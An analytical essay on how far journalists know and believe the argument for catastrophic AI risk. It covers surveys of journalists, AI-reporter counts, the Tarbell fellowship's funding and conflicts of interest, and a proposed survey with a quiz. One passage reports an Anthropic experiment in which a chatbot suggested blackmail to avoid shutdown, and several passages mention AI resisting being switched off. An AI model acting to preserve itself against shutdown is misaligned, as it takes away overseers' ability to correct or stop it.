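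A journalist who is "aware" of catastrophic AI risk may only have heard that some researchers fear AI could kill everyone. Others can also explain the reasoning, including why training might give a system the wrong goals. Awareness can also mean thinking that a catastrophe is likely. Understanding the argument and expecting a catastrophe do not always go together. Yann LeCun knows the argument and rejects it, while many people who were frightened in September 2026 probably could not have explained why a machine would seek power.

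There is good evidence that senior people in national news, including some of America's best-known hosts and columnists, had heard the warning about catastrophic AI risk well before Jacob Coxon resigned. *Time* put the words "The end of humanity" on its cover in June 2023, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. In 2025 Jon Stewart interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon had Nate Soares on his podcast, Howard Kurtz wrote a column about the alarm, and Jake Tapper gave a whole Sunday programme to AI. But there is no record of hosts who heard the warning and were not interested, and these examples don't show how aware local newsrooms are, or reporters who cover courts or sport.

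It is harder to tell how many journalists can explain the argument, because an interview is a poor test of what the interviewer knows. Geoff Bennett's questions to Hinton in 2023 suggest that he saw where the argument needed support. Kurtz was puzzled that scientists could lose control of something they had made, which suggests that he had not come across the usual answer. When Scott Pelley objected that people had designed neural networks, he may have been confused, or he may have known the answer and wanted viewers to hear it from Hinton. An editor who understands the argument may also cut it to fit a two-minute report.

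There is almost no evidence about how likely journalists think a catastrophe is, partly because news reporters usually keep such opinions out of their work. Columnists and online hosts do share theirs, but those with strong opinions are the most likely to do so.

### What surveys of journalists ask instead

The most careful recent survey is the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, based on responses from 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024. It found that 62 percent saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, with worries about public trust, accuracy and originality. The 62 percent figure does not measure concern about catastrophic AI risk.

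The survey also tested what the journalists knew about AI by asking them to mark six statements true or false, including that machine-learning algorithms learn from data and that biased data perpetuates social stereotypes. None of the statements concerned a system's goals or whether people could control it. Five of the six were true, and the researchers rated anyone with at least five correct answers as having relatively high knowledge, so a journalist who marked every statement true would have received that rating.

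Among journalists with long-term authority over a newsroom or division, 34 percent saw AI as a large opportunity for journalism, compared with 15 percent of all respondents. These senior journalists decide how many reporters cover AI, and their optimism might make them slower to believe warnings about it. But they could value AI as a newsroom tool and still fear superintelligence, and the survey had no question about that fear.

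Surveys of news executives deal mostly with business. *Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025) surveyed 326 news leaders in 51 countries about their priorities for the coming year. Seventy-four percent worried about losing visitors as search engines began answering questions with AI summaries. An editor with such concerns could spend much of the working week thinking about AI without needing an opinion on whether it might escape human control.

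*57.2% of journalists fear AI could replace more jobs* (2025), from the press-release company Pressat, described journalists as warning of "an AI takeover". The phrase referred to AI taking their jobs, so the piece is less relevant to catastrophic risk than it sounds.

### About twenty reporters

According to the best-known estimate, by Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication *Transformer*, only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full time and roughly 100 covered it part time. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post by one of his colleagues at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, reported the estimate in early 2025. Tarbell is a non-profit that trains journalists to cover AI and pays for them to work in newsrooms.

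The estimate, which does not include Tarbell's own fellows, was probably too low. Tarbell had 16 fellows in 2025, so if the estimate was right, Tarbell was paying for almost as many AI reporters as all the world's news organisations employed full time. The post does not explain how Hashim arrived at the estimate or what counts as full time, and Tarbell, which trains AI journalists, has an interest in there being a shortage of them.

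The count is also out of date. According to the post, AI was one of the few subjects on which newsrooms wanted more coverage, and they have been hiring since. In March 2026, for example, *Business Insider* announced two new reporters for AI and emerging technology, one of whom would concentrate on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Roush, 2026, *Business Insider hires two reporters to cover AI, emerging tech*). No newer count seems to have appeared.

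AI reporters would be a tiny minority of journalists even if there were ten times as many as Hashim thought. That would mean 1,200 people worldwide covering the subject at least part time, while the Reuters Institute puts the number of journalists working for British publications alone at about 68,000. Most of the editors who handle AI reporters' stories, and most of the hosts who interview their sources, learn about the argument in passing if they learn about it at all. This is a reason to expect poor understanding, but it doesn't measure it, because editors and hosts who don't specialize in AI can still read about the subject on their own.

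### What AI reporters say about their trade

Freethink asked several AI reporters why coverage of AI had been so much more extreme than coverage of social media. Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* said AI "can potentially have agency" and can grow exponentially, which comes close to the first step of the argument for loss of control. Benj Edwards of *Ars Technica* thought films had primed everyone to expect an AI takeover. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said there was no accountability in congratulating a company on its AI.

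These answers explain how an editor could run many stories about extinction without learning the argument behind them. Bad news holds people's attention, and an editor can commission another article knowing only that the subject is popular. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* wrote in 2023 that the newspaper's article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its article on the best cases.

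Journalists may also understand the warning and choose to write about something else. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic*, who has covered technology for nearly two decades, said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that a healthy press should focus on what is possible now rather than on hypotheticals. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said the pace of product announcements leaves newsrooms little time for in-depth reporting. A lack of coverage might therefore mean that journalists are unaware of the warning, disagree with it, or lack the time to report on it.

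*The Case for Journalism on AI* criticised many outlets for dismissing talk of humanlike AI as marketing. A reader replied that scepticism about rapid progress was "a perfectly valid opinion" and that Tarbell should not make its support depend on what journalists believe. The author agreed that the marketing charge was "not baseless", but still thought too few articles gave the best arguments on both sides. This second complaint is more useful because it also applies to credulous articles.

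### Remarks from September 2026

Two days after Coxon's post, Forlini wrote that his message had reached her group chat with other reporters, none of whom covers technology or AI. In her experience, no AI warning had reached it before. The same day, the British writer and broadcaster Doyle (2026) wrote in *Will AI kill us all?* that perhaps the biggest surprise was "how few people were already aware" of the situation.

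These remarks are weak evidence that journalists outside the technology desks had known nothing of the risk. Forlini was describing one group of friends, who may have heard earlier warnings and not thought them worth a message. Whoever asked her what to do could have known of the risk for years and only recently begun to take it seriously. Doyle was writing about people in general, and does not say how he knew what they had heard.

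Other journalists had the opposite impression. On 9 September, the day before Doyle expressed his surprise, Bennett told PBS viewers that such warnings now seemed to come all the time. Bennett had interviewed Hinton about the subject in 2023, so he would naturally notice them. Warzel told Straight Arrow that journalists on social media easily mistake a subject that fills their own feeds for one that everybody is discussing. People also write more readily about what surprises them, so a columnist whose friends had all heard of Hinton would have had no reason to mention it.

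### Fellowships, briefings and paid videos

Several organisations try to bring the argument to journalists directly, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has the most thorough programme. Its current fellowship runs from June 2026 to May 2027 and combines ten weeks of training in the fundamentals of AI journalism, a week-long meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area and nine months in a newsroom. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025) offered most fellows $60,000 to $80,000 and experienced ones up to $110,000. Past hosts include Bloomberg, *Time*, *The Guardian*, NBC News and, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, CBS News.

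In October 2026 Tarbell also began making grants to news organisations, and it plans to spend $10 million on them by the end of 2027. The first grant, of $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a new NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). NPR will receive a separate $250,000. Roose was already interested in catastrophic AI risk, having written about the 22-word statement and profiled Eliezer Yudkowsky for *The New York Times*, but the grant may let him spend more time on it.

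Briefings are cheaper and reach more senior people. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin presented their slides to the heads of major media organisations in 2023, and the Existential Risk Observatory has held events where researchers such as Yoshua Bengio meet journalists. An hour is enough to explain the argument, but the people giving the briefing usually already believe it. No published study seems to have tested what attendees remembered.

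Campaign groups also pay online creators, who reach far more people than the groups can. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science series *SciShow*, which got 1.8 million.

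The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley has a stricter condition, which is that 60 percent of what its creators publish during the eight weeks must be about AI's effects on society. Videos about jobs count, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly makes those, so the rule does not require anyone to predict extinction. A quota for a subject would still be unusual in a newsroom.

At the fellowship's closing event, the YouTuber Drew Spartz explained how he had rescued an unsuccessful video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. The detail was real, but Spartz was recommending to other creators the same kind of editing that has distorted the warning in newspapers.

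ControlAI's payment determined the subject of one episode but evidently did not change Green's mind. He said he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes other opinions seriously and has interviewed people who hold them.

### Who pays for the reporting

The objection to all this is that donors with an opinion about AI risk are paying for its coverage. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in Manifund's grants database, lists about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave 89 percent. Jaan Tallinn gave 8 percent and the Future of Life Institute less than 1 percent.

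NBC News reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, paid in part by the Future of Life Institute, one of those non-profits. OpenAI complained privately to NBC in late 2025. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, writes that the company was frustrated with who had paid for the story, not with the reporting. NBC then added a disclosure, which should have been there from the start because readers could not otherwise have known about the funding.

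The institute's contribution is very small, however, and focusing on it distracts from a more serious conflict of interest. About 97 percent of Tarbell's money has come from Tallinn and from the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. Both men were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Tarbell's fellows report on Anthropic and its competitors. That is a reason to disclose the funding in any fellow's story about an AI company, whether or not the story mentions extinction.

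The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* tried to show that the fellowship affects coverage. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But its examples include deepfakes, cheating, the electricity that data centres use and chatbots that might encourage eating disorders. Critics who call extinction a distraction want more coverage of these subjects. The review also did not compare the fellows with other reporters, who may write about safety just as often. Researchers could compare fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets, or with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

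Tarbell answers that it has a "strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write. Editors at the host newsrooms assign and edit the stories, and Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, not for their beliefs. Tani credits fellows with scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic. *Transformer*, which Tarbell publishes, has stricter written rules. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* names its main funder, promises to disclose the relationship in stories about its funders, and forbids staff to own shares in the companies they cover. It also states the publication's view that AI could pose risks to the whole of society, so readers can allow for it.

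These safeguards protect well against a donor who wants to change a story. They have less effect on which subjects get covered, because a newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will publish more about AI than it otherwise would, perhaps while cutting other jobs. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing large layoffs. Tani thinks editors should hesitate before accepting journalists from an organisation with an ideological point of view. Semafor, where he works, took a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing anything by the fellow.

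AI companies fund journalism too. In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a Lenfest Institute programme that helps news organisations use AI (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026). The amount matches Tarbell's new grants, but it pays for tools rather than coverage of AI. In April OpenAI had also bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, for a reported price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars (Semafor, *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem*, 2026), several times what Tarbell has received in total.

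The Pulitzer Center, which runs a rival fellowship, attributes the warnings to companies that sell AI. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses the big technology companies of capturing media with grants and pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives." The fellowship offers nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's present effects. The Washington Examiner instead attributes the alarm to donors who distrust AI, though two such donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, also have ties to companies that sell it.

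Freethink wants reporters to tell audiences who funds the people giving a warning. They should, and they should also say who funds the people who dismiss it. But a journalist who knows who the funders are could still be unable to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off.

### A survey that would answer the question

The 2024 British survey is a good model for sampling journalists. Researchers randomly selected 18,263 journalists from a commercial database and sent each up to ten emails. The final sample was 1,004 journalists, about 5.5 percent of those invited. About 166 of them had long-term authority over a newsroom or division, which would be enough to estimate senior journalists' awareness to within about eight percentage points. Adding a few questions about catastrophic risk to a repeat of that survey would be a cheap start.

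Surveying editors, columnists and hosts at the leading national outlets would require a different method. At a response rate of 5.5 percent, researchers would have to invite more than 3,600 of them to hear from 200, and there may not be that many. They could instead list everyone in those jobs at perhaps 30 newspapers, networks and large podcasts, telephone them all, and promise never to name a person or an outlet. Surveying AI reporters as well would show how far the others lag behind specialists. The invitation should mention science and technology news in general, since people who already care about AI would be more likely to answer a survey about it.

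Interviewers should first ask what could go badly wrong because of AI over the next few decades, without hinting at an answer. They should then ask whether respondents have heard that some researchers fear human extinction, and roughly when they first heard it. People often claim to have heard of things they have not, so the list of warnings should include an invented one. If 15 percent recognise the invented warning, the figure for the real one is probably too high.

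The interviewer could test understanding by asking respondents to explain in a few sentences why an AI system might resist being switched off, and then to give the best reason to doubt that it will. Two people would mark each answer without knowing who wrote it. A short true-or-false quiz about the argument, with half the statements false, would catch common mistakes.

| Statement about the argument for loss of control | Correct answer |
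|---|---|
| An AI system would have to be conscious before it could seek control | False |
| Staying switched on would help a system reach almost any goal | True |
| Developers write a modern AI model's goals into it line by line | False |
| A system can do well in training and still have learned the wrong goal | True |
| The argument is mainly about the chatbots now on sale | False |
| Building a dangerous system would not require anyone to intend harm | True |

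Someone who marked every statement true would get three out of six, which is no better than guessing. A sceptic could get all six right, because the test covers the content of the argument, not whether it is correct.

Questions about likelihood should come last. They should specify an outcome and a time period and allow "I don't know" as an answer, because wording can greatly change the results, as it has in surveys of AI researchers. It would also help to ask whether respondents had attended a briefing or worked with a Tarbell fellow, although people who agree to do either may already have been interested.

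Suppose 90 of 100 editors had heard the warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, 20 could explain it and 10 thought a catastrophe likely. Better briefings might then change coverage considerably. If 70 could explain the warning and still only 10 thought a catastrophe likely, limited coverage would mostly reflect the editors' judgement, and anyone who wanted more coverage would need to give them new evidence.
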